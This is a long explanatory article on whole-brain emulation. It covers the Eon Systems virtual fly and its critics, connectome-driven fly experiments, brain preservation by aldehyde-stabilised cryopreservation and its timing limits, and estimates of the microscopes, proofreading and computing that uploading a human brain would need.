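In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. Beside it, dots in the shape of a fly's brain light up. In a post that Human Progress republished as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" were driving the behaviour. A couple of days after the video came out, the chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and millions of people saw the claim.

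The company explained the system on 10 March in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Shiu, who is Eon's head of engineering, and his team had joined his brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body that other researchers had made from X-ray scans of a real fly. The system repeats four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as dust gathering on the antennae or a leg touching sugar, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons.
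2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through its roughly 140,000 neurons over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads a few output neurons that the engineers picked by hand and turns their activity into commands. One called oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, certain antennal neurons start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the loop begins again.

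Eon Systems admits that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. The third step is a bigger limitation. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but Eon uses only a handful. In a real fly, these commands go to the ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which coordinates the six legs. Eon's fly has no nerve cord, so its legs follow controllers already trained to walk by imitating real flies. The engineers also chose by hand how far a given amount of activity should turn the body. They compare this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. Eon calls even the visual activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

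Preserving Hope explains that the video is weak evidence because the body already has walking, grooming and feeding built in. A short script could replace the brain model and the fly would look much the same: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward. The brain model may well be doing something realistic, but nobody could tell from watching the fly. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in balance can turn a badly timed signal into a normal step, and that the virtual world may offer only one sensible thing to do at a time, which gives the brain model few chances to produce the wrong behavior.

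Two weeks after Eon's announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team posted a demonstration in which they connected a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body and trained a network between the two until the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that connecting any random network to the body the way Eon did might produce a walking fly. Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body, while Eon says it set its link by hand, but in both systems the fly learned to walk through training outside the connectome.

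Andregg told critics that uploading has different levels. Preserving Hope replies that on this view Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before Eon gave it a body. Shiu told The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg is right that an emulation can be more or less accurate, but Eon has not shown that its fly has any memory or habit of the fly whose brain was mapped. The company now hopes to emulate a mouse, and eventually a human, according to ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly’s brain to Matrix* (2026).

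### Testing the wiring in a body

Two newer maps include the nerve cord. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one that Google, the Janelia campus and their partners made of a male fly. The map contains about 166,000 neurons, some 33,000 of them in the cord. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of this connectome playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked at the code he could find and concluded that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player hardly used its vision and could play only one track.

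The other map comes from a female fly. It shows local circuits throughout the body working together, with no single centre controlling them, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used this map in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* for a much fairer test than Eon's. They gave its 172,433 neurons the constants from Shiu's model without changing any. They also built a scrambled version in which each neuron had the same number of connections but different partners.

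They began without a body and stimulated 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. Seven worked as they do in a real fly and stopped working in the scrambled version. One group of neurons could generally drive another if it supplied at least 2% of the second group's input synapses.

Some of the failures showed what the map lacks. In a real fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump, partly through gap junctions. The map records only chemical synapses, so the model's giant fibre had no effect until the researchers added a connection by hand. Steering failed because the model had no background activity. A fly turns by shortening its steps on one side, which requires lowering existing activity, but the model's steering neurons could only add activity, and the simulated fly turned the wrong way. Once the smell receptors supplied some background activity, one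 of the two types of steering neuron worked correctly.

The team then put the network in the NeuroMechFly body and let it look for 32 sources of odour behind walls.

| Version of the fly | Sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Scrambled wiring | 18% |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |

The body's senses mattered as much as the wiring. When the researchers switched off the senses and replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, the fly reached only 2% of the sources. A human upload would likewise need a body that responds to what it does.

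The experiment has a weakness similar to Eon's. A rule the researchers wrote works out which side the odour is coming from. The connectome mainly supplies one number, which determines whether the fly turns towards or away from the odour, and how strongly. In a smaller arena, flies without a mushroom body found nothing, but when the researchers fixed that number by hand, every fly found every source. The scrambled version shows that the number depends on the real wiring, but the wiring didn't have to work out a route.

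### Mice

Mouse research is at a much earlier stage. The largest detailed map, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which is 0.2% of the brain but contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Human proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The next projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres. Microscopes can record the activity of about a million neurons in a living mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, but too slowly to catch every spike. Models of mouse cortex, like Blue Brain's rat models, use mostly assumed connections, so they describe a typical piece of cortex rather than the brain of a particular mouse.

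Success with flies may not carry over to mammals. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines what they can do, while learning shapes much more of what mammalian cortex does. A fly hatches with most of its abilities, but Ruth had to learn to speak, do her job and recognise her sister.

### The missing rules for learning

Nearly all of these models have fixed connections, so a virtual fly does not get better at finding food with practice. To let a model learn, its builders have to give each type of synapse a rule for when it strengthens or weakens, by how much, under the influence of which chemicals, and for how long. A scan of a dead brain might show how strong a synapse was, but not the rule by which it changed. Finding the rules would require experiments on living cells of each type, which would be expensive in themselves.

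In a fly, an odour activates a small group of Kenyon cells, neurons in the mushroom body that connect to output neurons favouring approach or avoidance. If something bad happens while a Kenyon cell is active, dopamine weakens some of its output synapses, and the fly learns to avoid the odour. Minnick and colleagues added this one rule to their model. Before training, all 20 simulated flies walked to the odour, and afterwards none did.

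This looked like normal learning, but the flies avoided the odour just as much after the researchers gave the punishment signal without it. This happened because about two-thirds of the model's Kenyon cells fired even when there was nothing to smell, whereas in a real fly only 5 to 10% respond to an odour. When the researchers reduced the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its strength, the flies learned to avoid the odour only if it came with punishment. Before training, both the faulty and the corrected flies had walked to the odour every time.

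The same could happen to Ruth. On Saturday her upload might recognise her sister, tell Ruth's stories and pass every test her family could think of. But if its learning rules let the effects of a bad experience spread too widely, one unpleasant phone call with her sister might leave it afraid of the telephone and wary of the whole family, when Ruth would have been cross for an afternoon. New experiences might wipe out old memories if its synapses changed too easily, and it would never get used to its new life if they changed too little. After a year her friends might still recognise her but feel that she had become a different sort of person.

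They would also have trouble saying why. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect uploading to change people's personality, desires and goals simply because leaving one's body behind is such an upheaval. They therefore suggest testing an upload immediately, before it has had time to react. That is a sensible way to find errors in the scan, but it would miss wrong learning rules, which would not yet have had any effect.

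### How to test an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on wiring accuracy, the share of neurons included, variety of cell types, plasticity, the detail of each neuron, chemical signalling and precision in time. A model that met their minimum criteria for an emulation could still be inaccurate, so it would need other tests too.

One test is whether a model can predict brain activity that its builders did not use to make it. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish for two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual scene. They trained a program on eight of them and had it predict activity during the ninth. It predicted the next moment better than later ones. The program used only patterns in the recordings and contained no wiring diagram, so a model can do quite well on such a test without being an emulation.

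Perturbation tests are harder for an inaccurate model to pass. Silencing a neuron should have the same effects in the model as in the animal. Testing every pair of neurons in a fly would be difficult because its brain has about 20 billion ordered pairs. One proposal is to test only the 0.01% that share a synapse, or about two million. This assumes that neurons without a shared synapse hardly affect each other, which the worm experiments give some reason to doubt.

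Tests of behaviour need controls like Minnick's scrambled wiring, because the brain model could otherwise get credit for behaviour produced by a well-designed body or a helpful rule. The Carboncopies Foundation would also compare activity inside the model with activity in the animal, including when the animal isn't performing a particular task. For example, it asks whether a digital fly's internal compass works like a real fly's.

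To test a person's upload, Linssen and Koene propose measuring everything from reaction times, language and planning to professional skills and private memories. The upload should match the person rather than score highly, so a dyslexic person's upload should be dyslexic too. Private memories are especially important to test because someone could lose many of them without behaving oddly. Linssen and Koene warn that synapses missed during tracing could cause a kind of amnesia. Minnick's fly suggests how easily this might go unnoticed. It still found 95% of the sources, even though its map contains only about a fifth as many output synapses per Kenyon cell as an earlier map, and those synapses store what a fly has learned about odours.

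Linssen and Koene consider even thorough testing necessary but not sufficient. Ruth's technicians would have to test her several times before the scan, because anyone's results vary from day to day. They could also teach her something new and see whether the upload learned similar things at the same speed. But she dies on Friday, so they could never find out how much of that lesson she would have remembered a year later.

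## Whether a preserved brain keeps the person

The scanner in Ruth's case doesn't exist yet, so anyone who dies in the near future could be uploaded only from a preserved brain. Preservation is also the first step of a destructive scan. Suppose that instead of scanning Ruth on Monday, technicians preserve her brain when she dies on Friday. Her upload might then remember making peace with her sister on Wednesday. That depends on how quickly the technicians work after her heart stops, and on whether memories lie in the structures they preserve.

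### Fixation and cryonics

The best-tested method is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Aurelia Song, who went on to co-found Nectome, developed it with the cryobiologist Greg Fahy in 2015. In the version Nectome has adapted for use after death, it works like this:

1. Shortly before death, the patient receives a blood thinner, which helps to keep clots from blocking the brain's vessels.
2. Once the heart has stopped, surgeons insert tubes into the large arteries beside it and wash out the blood.
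3. They pump in an aldehyde, a chemical related to embalming fluid. It links neighbouring proteins together, which kills any living cells but holds their structure in place.
4. Over several hours they add cryoprotectants, antifreeze chemicals that replace much of the water. Getting these past the blood-brain barrier was the hardest part of the method to work out.
5. They cool the body to about −32°C. The cryoprotectants prevent ice from forming at that temperature.

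Song's team expects the preservation to last for thousands of years. Based on chemical calculations, they estimate that key molecules would degrade by as little as 0.1% in 6,000 years, according to Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026).

Conventional cryonics leaves out the aldehyde. Technicians fill the brain with cryoprotectant and cool it, usually to −196°C in liquid nitrogen, until it turns into a kind of glass. But without the aldehyde, the cryoprotectant draws water out of the brain and shrinks it. Researchers who treated rabbit brains this way found no visible ice damage, but the shrinkage was bad enough to obscure the anatomy, according to a 2026 abstract republished by the Lifeboat Foundation. They also examined samples from a man whose brain had been short of oxygen for two days before his legal death and then went untreated for three hours,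 according to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*. After four years in liquid nitrogen, his synapses were still recognisable, and diluting the cryoprotectant restored some cells to their normal shape. The shrinkage may therefore hide much of the wiring without destroying it. Still, *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, lists aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation as the only method shown to preserve a mammal's connectome.

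That evidence comes from a contest run by Kenneth Hayworth's Brain Preservation Foundation. Song (2026) recounts in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* that Hayworth watched for three days while she preserved a rabbit and a pig, and put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them. He then imaged randomly chosen pieces of both brains at a resolution of 8 to 16 nanometres, fine enough to follow the connections at a synapse about 100 nanometres wide. He and Sebastian Seung traced neurons through the images, and Song won the prize for large mammals in 2018. The result is based on samples, since nobody has traced a whole pig brain.

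The preservation method may also limit how someone can be revived. No current technique can restart a chemically fixed brain, so a patient who trusts only gradual replacement has a reason to prefer conventional cryonics, even though it leaves the brain's wiring harder to read.

### The 2026 pig study

Song preserved the prize-winning animals while they were alive under anaesthesia, and the fixative killed them. No surgeon may legally do this to a person. She spent most of the next decade adapting the method so that it could start after death, and her team published the results in March 2026.

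The researchers used pigs because a pig's brain and circulation resemble a human's. After each pig's heart stopped, they operated, washed out the blood and preserved the brain with a chemical fixative. They then examined wide areas under a light microscope to find any patches the fixative had missed, and used electron microscopes to build three-dimensional images of small samples. The washout had to start within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, according to the abstract in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*. When it did, membranes and synapses looked intact and the team could follow fibres from one image to the next. At around 18 minutes, the cells had clearly broken down, according to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026).

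Nectome tells customers that the limit is twelve minutes, a figure from the team's experiments on rats. The team measured a limit of fourteen minutes in pigs, so the twelve-minute deadline leaves about two minutes to spare. Song's fastest operation on a pig took four and a half minutes. If surgeons matched that with Ruth, a doctor would have seven and a half minutes to declare her dead.

The table lists the pig results alongside others. Song reports the results for the rat and the 46-year-old man, who donated his body after an assisted death. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes the last case, in which pathologists removed a patient's brain the morning after her death and soaked it in fixative.

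| Time from death to treatment | Brain | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rabbit and pig | Traceable |
| 5 minutes | Rat | Traceable |
| Up to about 14 minutes | Pig | Traceable |
| About 18 minutes | Pig | Clear cellular breakdown |
| About 90 minutes | Man with motor neurone disease | Not traceable, and some regions received no fixative |
| 20 hours, partly refrigerated | Woman after assisted suicide | Synapses visible, but tissue full of small holes |

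The man's brain is the best-preserved whole human brain Song has seen, but Hayworth does not think anyone could trace its neural connections. Nobody has yet shown that the preservation method works in a human.

The sharp time limit on preserving a brain comes more from its blood vessels than from its neurons. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026) describes how, without oxygen, clots form, the tissue around the vessels swells and the vessel walls contract, so the fixative can no longer reach every region. The neurons keep their structure for longer. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, most respondents guessed that the synapses of a cooled brain would become untraceable, even to future technology, between three hours and five days after cardiac arrest. A brain may still hold a good deal of information after its vessels are damaged, but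 nobody knows how to get preservatives to all of it in time.

### Why patients would have to choose when to die

Song once hoped for a limit of two hours, which would have let hospices offer preservation after a natural death. A limit of fourteen minutes is too short for that. The timing of a natural death is hard to predict, and failing circulation can damage the brain long before the heart stops. Assisted dying lets the patient choose the day, so a surgical team can wait in the next room.

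Nectome plans to work in Oregon, where patients from other states can also receive medical aid in dying. Harms described the process in *Nectome* in April 2026, after visiting the company. Two doctors must agree that the patient has less than six months to live, and the patient normally waits 15 days after first asking. At a converted house near Portland, she would say goodbye to her family and drink the drugs herself while a nurse monitored her heart. Surgery would begin once the nurse declared her dead.

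The company was selling places at a list price of $250,000 but had not yet performed the procedure on a client. In May, Hoodline reported that the company planned to invite terminally ill volunteers within months, and that they would have to donate their bodies for research. Clients can refuse particular methods of revival. Song suggests in *Less Dead* that someone might permit destructive uploading only after 1,000 other people had tried it and liked it.

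Harms bought two preservations and wants Nectome to succeed, but identifies a serious gap in its evidence. The pigs were young and healthy and, as far as Harms knows, did not die from drugs they swallowed. A patient who drinks the drugs may take 50 minutes to die, and sometimes hours. Her breathing slows during that time, so her brain may run short of oxygen before she dies. Nectome's twelve-minute figure applies after "a quick respiratory death". Harms gives a 45% chance that at least a quarter of cases will go wrong in ways that prevent the fixative from reaching the whole brain.

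Starting preservation before the heart stops would avoid most of this. In the survey of 334 US physicians, 44.3% supported doing so for patients who had chosen both assisted dying and preservation, and 28.8% opposed it. Under present law, though, Ruth would have to accept the delay. She might also have to give up weeks or months of life, since waiting for a natural death would probably ruin the preservation. That possible loss weakens the argument that a dying person has nothing to lose.

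### What the experts think

Song writes in *Less Dead* that Nectome preserves all the information revival would need. The microscope images support only the narrower claim that the wiring in the samples can still be traced. Whether the wider claim is true depends on how brains store memories.

There is good evidence that long-term memories do not need continuous brain activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients wake with their memories. Researchers have also made animals recall a particular memory by stimulating the neurons that were active when it formed. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie cite both findings in *What are memories made of?* Neither finding shows which details of a neuron or synapse a copy must include.

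Between August and October 2024, 312 neuroscientists responded to a survey on that question. Of these, 33 specialized in how brains store memories, and the other 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. Only 45.6% agreed that anyone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a static record of a brain, even one detailed down to individual molecules. Many thought the reader would also need recordings of brain activity or information about the animal's experiences. A brain could therefore keep a memory that nobody can read without this extra information.

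The median respondent gave a 41% chance that a brain preserved with aldehyde and cryoprotectant would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some memories. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents may hold a view near the median. The median chance that an emulation would accurately reproduce the original's long-term memory was 40% if scientists had activity recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded the individual's own brain cells. Nobody can make such recordings across a human brain, so the 40% figure applies to Ruth. It is surprisingly close to the 41% for decoding some memories, which should be much easier. The extra recordings assumed in the emulation question may explain part of this, but some respondents were probably expressing a general attitude to the whole idea.

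They also estimated when there would be a 50% chance that someone had emulated a given species. The median dates were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. These forecasts are two years old and don't account for AI progress since then.

The physicians were more doubtful. The 150 primary care doctors and 184 specialists who answered in October 2025 gave a median estimate of 25.5% that a preserved brain keeps enough information. According to Epocrates, neurosurgeons gave revival the highest ratings, and doctors in palliative care and radiology gave it the lowest. Most physicians have no special knowledge of how brains store memories, though they know a great deal about how people die.

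The third survey went to 46 people who work in or promote human preservation, and 22 replied. Of the 21 who answered a question about evidence, 17 said a traceable connectome would make them at least 95% confident that a brain had kept most of its long-term memories and the information critical to identity. Four said no indirect measurement could convince them. On average, respondents gave a 38% chance that today's methods would fail even if performed perfectly. They thought emulation was the form of revival most likely to arrive first, but disagreed about whether it would really be revival.

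The people who ran these surveys have an interest in the answers. Andrew McKenzie worked on all three and is employed by a brain preservation organisation. Emil Kendziorra, who worked on the survey of neuroscientists, runs a company that sells preservation, and CryoDAO, which funds preservation research, paid for that survey. To avoid attracting only enthusiasts, the researchers mentioned the neuroscience of memory but not preservation in their invitation. They also published the responses, but only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others replied.

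The wording matters more than the sponsors because the headline estimates all assume a successful or ideal preservation, and no human brain has yet had one. If Ruth had a 50% chance of a good preservation, the neuroscientists' 40% would fall to 20%, without accounting for doubts about whether the emulation would be conscious or would be her.

### Reading a memory from a fixed brain

An experiment could replace some of these opinions with evidence. Researchers could teach each of ten mice a different route through a maze with eight left-or-right turns, then preserve their brains. A second team, who had never seen the mice run, would try to work out each route from the brain alone. There are 256 possible routes, so a team that guessed would most likely get none of the ten right. Even three or four correct answers would be strong evidence that preserved brains keep memories. The researchers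 could then repeat the test with brains preserved 5, 14 and 18 minutes after death, to find out whether memories disappear before, when or after the wiring becomes untraceable.

Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation offer a $100,000 prize for a reading of this kind. Mapping ten mouse brains is far beyond present methods, so a first attempt might use flies, which store what they learn about odours in a small, well-mapped set of synapses. The second team would have to identify the odour each fly had learned to avoid.

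A failed reading would be harder to interpret, because the memory might be gone or might still be there in a code the second team did not understand. A fixed mouse can never run the maze again, so researchers have to read its memories from the preserved brain. Conventional cryonics in principle allows a simpler test, since researchers could warm the animal up and see whether it still remembers the maze. They have revived frozen nematode worms and restored electrical activity in frozen slices of mouse brain, but nobody has revived a whole mammal.

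## What scanning and running a human brain would take, and what superhuman AI would change

Suppose technicians reach Ruth within minutes of her death and the fixative gets to every part of her brain. They now have about 1.2 litres of preserved tissue, but nobody can map the wiring of a piece that large. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to trace its wiring is about one cubic millimetre, which surgeons took from the temporal lobe of a patient with epilepsy. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) reports that one electron microscope needed 326 days to image it. At that rate, the same microscope would need about a million years to image Ruth's whole brain.

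### From fixed tissue to a running model

The route from her brain to an upload has six main steps.

1. Technicians cut the fixed brain into blocks small enough for stains to soak through.
2. They prepare each block for the microscope. For electron microscopy, they stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium and cut it into slices 30 to 40 nanometres thick. For expansion microscopy, they soak it in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, which swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly.
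3. Microscopes image every slice or layer.
4. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through them.
5. People proofread the result. They join pieces of a neuron that the software split and separate neurons that it merged.
6. Modellers turn the map into equations, with values for each neuron and synapse and rules for how they change, and connect the model to a body.

Cutting a human brain into slices 3 millimetres across and 40 nanometres thick would produce about 3.3 billion slices and take 200 automatic cutting machines more than 11 years. An axon that runs for one millimetre through a stack of these slices crosses 25,000 of them, and a few lost or folded slices can interrupt the tracing of the axon.

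### Electron and expansion microscopy

Electron microscopes can easily resolve the parts that matter, including the thinnest axons, which are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse, which is 20 to 30 nanometres wide. Light microscopes blur together anything closer than about 250 nanometres, so expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue until they can resolve these parts. LICONN, an expansion method tested on mouse brain, enlarges tissue about 16-fold and resolves roughly 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its reconstructions were about as accurate as those from electron microscopes.

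The two methods differ more in what they show about molecules. Different receptor proteins look alike in an electron microscope. The images do show the size of each synapse, which predicts its strength well in at least one area of mouse cortex. Expanded tissue can take fluorescent labels for four to six proteins at a time, or about 20 if technicians wash and stain it repeatedly. With LICONN, researchers could tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and see gap junctions, which the fly's wiring map leaves out.

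### How many microscopes a scan would need

The fastest commercial electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. Each covers up to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, allowing for downtime. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels that are 10 nanometres on a side, so scanning it would take one microscope about 80 years, or 20 microscopes about four years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger and would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

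These figures appear in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong forum memo that gives the most detailed public estimate of how superhuman AI would affect uploading. It describes the mouse scan as already done with 20 microscopes, but Zanichelli and colleagues presented it as a projection. Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the memo's appendices, so the other figures need checking too.

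The memo estimates that imaging a human brain with expansion microscopy would take about 16,000 microscope-years. LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre on an ordinary microscope. At that rate, a human brain would take 890,000 microscope-years. A newer microscope, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times as fast, and dividing by 56 gives 16,000. The arithmetic is correct, but ExA-SPIM covers tissue quickly partly because its voxels are large. Collins and colleagues calculate that even in tissue expanded 24-fold, the voxels would measure 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres, which is probably too coarse for tracing. Reducing the width to the 13 nanometres they consider safe would take about 77-fold expansion.

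A different microscope images the top layer of an expanded block of tissue, dissolves that layer with ultraviolet light, and then images the next. Collins and colleagues estimate that with 4.5-fold expansion it could scan a human brain in 11,363 microscope-years, which is similar to the previous total. The memo's figure may therefore be about right, though for the wrong reason. But nobody has yet used this microscope with that much expansion. Its developers expanded the tissue only 2-fold and could not reconstruct some dendrites and synapses. Dissolving each layer also seems to rule out the repeated staining that reveals 20 proteins.

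| Method | Mouse brain, microscope-years | Human brain, microscope-years |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 80 | 190,000 |
| Fastest electron microscope in Collins and colleagues' comparison | 140 | 333,000 |
| LICONN on an ordinary microscope | 370 | 890,000 |
| LICONN at ExA-SPIM's speed | 7 | 16,000 |
| Dissolving layers, 4.5-fold expansion | 5 | 11,400 |
| Two other light microscopes, 24-fold expansion | 155 to 227 | 373,000 to 545,000 |

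The last row shows that expansion alone does not make scanning faster, and the hope of a quick scan depends on one or two designs. If the layer-dissolving microscope works as hoped, scanning Ruth's brain in a year would take about 11,400 microscopes at $300,000 each, or $3.4 billion. Nectome's 2023 figure of under $100 million looks far too low, because $100 million would buy only 333 of these microscopes, which would need 34 years to finish the scan.

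Preparing the tissue is a smaller problem. The memo assumes 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, each needing 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling, which is a year's work for 1,000 to 2,000 people. It also allows 10 to 20 rooms for the swelling gel, but that figure relies on an error in an appendix, which gives the size of an expanded block as 16 centimetres. A one-millimetre block expanded 16-fold is 1.6 centimetres wide, so the gel in process at any moment would fill about 27 litres, a thousandth of the volume in the appendix.

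X-rays might eventually beat both methods. SYNAPSE, a group of about ten synchrotrons (large machines that produce intense X-rays), plans to map a human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres and aims for 0.2 cubic millimetres a second. At that speed, one beamline could image Ruth's brain in 69 days, but the images would not show synapses. Expanding the tissue 20-fold would in principle bring the resolution to 15 nanometres, but the brain would have 8,000 times the volume and take 1,500 years to image.

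### Storage, proofreading and cost

At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, the images of one human brain would fill about 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 × 10²¹ bytes), around 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Collins and colleagues assume 18-nanometre voxels and one byte each, so their total is 206 exabytes, and the hard disks would cost about $2.3 billion. Compression can shrink electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making the tracing worse. The finished map, with 170 trillion synapses at about 100 bits each, would take up roughly 2 petabytes, less than a millionth of the 2.4 zettabytes of images.

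Proofreading is far more expensive. Experts needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. Google's tracing system PATHFINDER has since made proofreading about 80 times faster, and Schons gives its rate as 67,200 cubic microns an hour. A mouse brain would then need 7 million hours, or about $74 million at the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders cost. A human brain would still need 18 billion hours, or $180 billion, more than 50 times the cost of the microscopes.

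E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, wants to avoid most of this work by giving each neuron a barcode. A virus carries genes for up to 18 marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own combination, so software can recognise the same cell on both sides of a gap. In mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. E11 Bio (2024) expects its method to make mapping a whole brain at least 100 times cheaper. But neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so barcoding cannot help with a brain that is already fixed. A virus would have to infect nearly all of Ruth's neurons before she died, but the best one that Zanichelli and colleagues describe reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells from the bloodstream.

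The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. For mice, proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 a neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' research, projects about $1 a neuron by 2030, which would make a human connectome cost $86 billion. To map a human connectome for $1 billion, researchers would have to lower the cost to about one cent a neuron.

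### The computer

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power for a moderately detailed model, in which each neuron has five electrical compartments and each synapse weakens or strengthens briefly with use. The software updates everything 10,000 times a second:

- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million operations a second = 3 × 10¹⁷
- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 operations a second = 1.36 × 10¹⁹

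The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and synapses account for 98% of it. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on this kind of work, so running Ruth at normal speed would take about 209,000 H100s.

Most of those updates change nothing, because a typical neuron fires only a few times a second. Event-driven software updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which could reduce the arithmetic 10- to 50-fold. Including long-term learning would then roughly double the arithmetic. The memo's appendix gives about 5,000 as the number of chips needed for the arithmetic, but the correct figure is about 10,000, because the appendix counts the benefit of less precise numbers twice.

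The chips must also hold the current state of every synapse in fast memory, even when the synapse is idle. With learning included, the memo puts this at 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so memory alone calls for 37,500 to 62,500 chips. Yet the memo's headline range is 10,000 to 40,000. The difference comes from compression:

| What the engineers do | Memory needed | Chips, by division | Chips in the memo |
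|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 5 petabytes | 62,500 | About 60,000 |
| Store values less precisely | 3.5 petabytes | 43,750 | 40,000 |
| Also delete about 40% of synapses | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Delete about 70% instead | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 10,000 |

The engineers would delete the weakest synapses, but nobody has tested how this affects a detailed brain model. Deletion might be acceptable for a generic brain, but it is a serious risk for Ruth, since faint memories may depend on weak synapses and learning might have strengthened some of them later. Until someone shows that deletion is harmless, 40,000 to 60,000 chips is a more sensible estimate for an upload.

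Even a total of 170 trillion synapses may be too low, because the neocortex alone has about 164 trillion, which leaves only 6 trillion for the rest of the brain. If the true number is closer to 1,000 trillion, the top of the range Zanichelli and colleagues give, the memory and most of the arithmetic needed would increase almost sixfold.

At $2 per chip per hour, running Ruth would cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year, on the memo's central estimate of 20,000 chips. Without compression, it would cost $125,000 an hour, or $1.1 billion a year. By the memo's estimate, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 is equivalent to 40 million H100s, enough to run 640 to 2,000 people if the chips did nothing else. Chips with more memory would reduce these costs, but memory has improved much more slowly than processing speed. The supercomputer El Capitan has about 5.4 petabytes of fast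 memory, so it could hold roughly one person.

Researchers at Fudan University in China have simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, mostly because chips had to wait for signals from one another, so about five minutes of brain activity took around ten hours. The researchers gave each neuron only about 600 synapses and guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own team. The experiment shows that computers can handle that many neurons, but it did not come close to uploading the man who was scanned.

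Copying a brain may take much more computing power than matching its abilities. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks. That is 14,000 times less than the first estimate for running Ruth, because a program that does the same tasks doesn't have to reproduce every synapse.

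### Forecasts without superhuman AI

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap forecast when computers would be fast enough to emulate a brain, but not when anyone would have the brain data to run on them. Its dates depend on how much detail an emulation needs. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists them as 2019 for a network of spiking neurons (10¹⁸ operations a second), 2033 for detailed electrical activity (10²²), and 2044 for the chemistry inside cells (10²⁵). Supercomputers reached the first level in the early 2020s, slightly later than forecast. Later forecasters have paid more attention to the lack of brain data.

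| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Schons, 2026 | Emulation of a fly or young fish | 2029 to 2034 |
| Wellcome, 2023 | Mouse connectome | 2033 to 2038 |
| Schons, 2026 | Mouse emulation, for about $1 billion | 2030s, perhaps ten years later |
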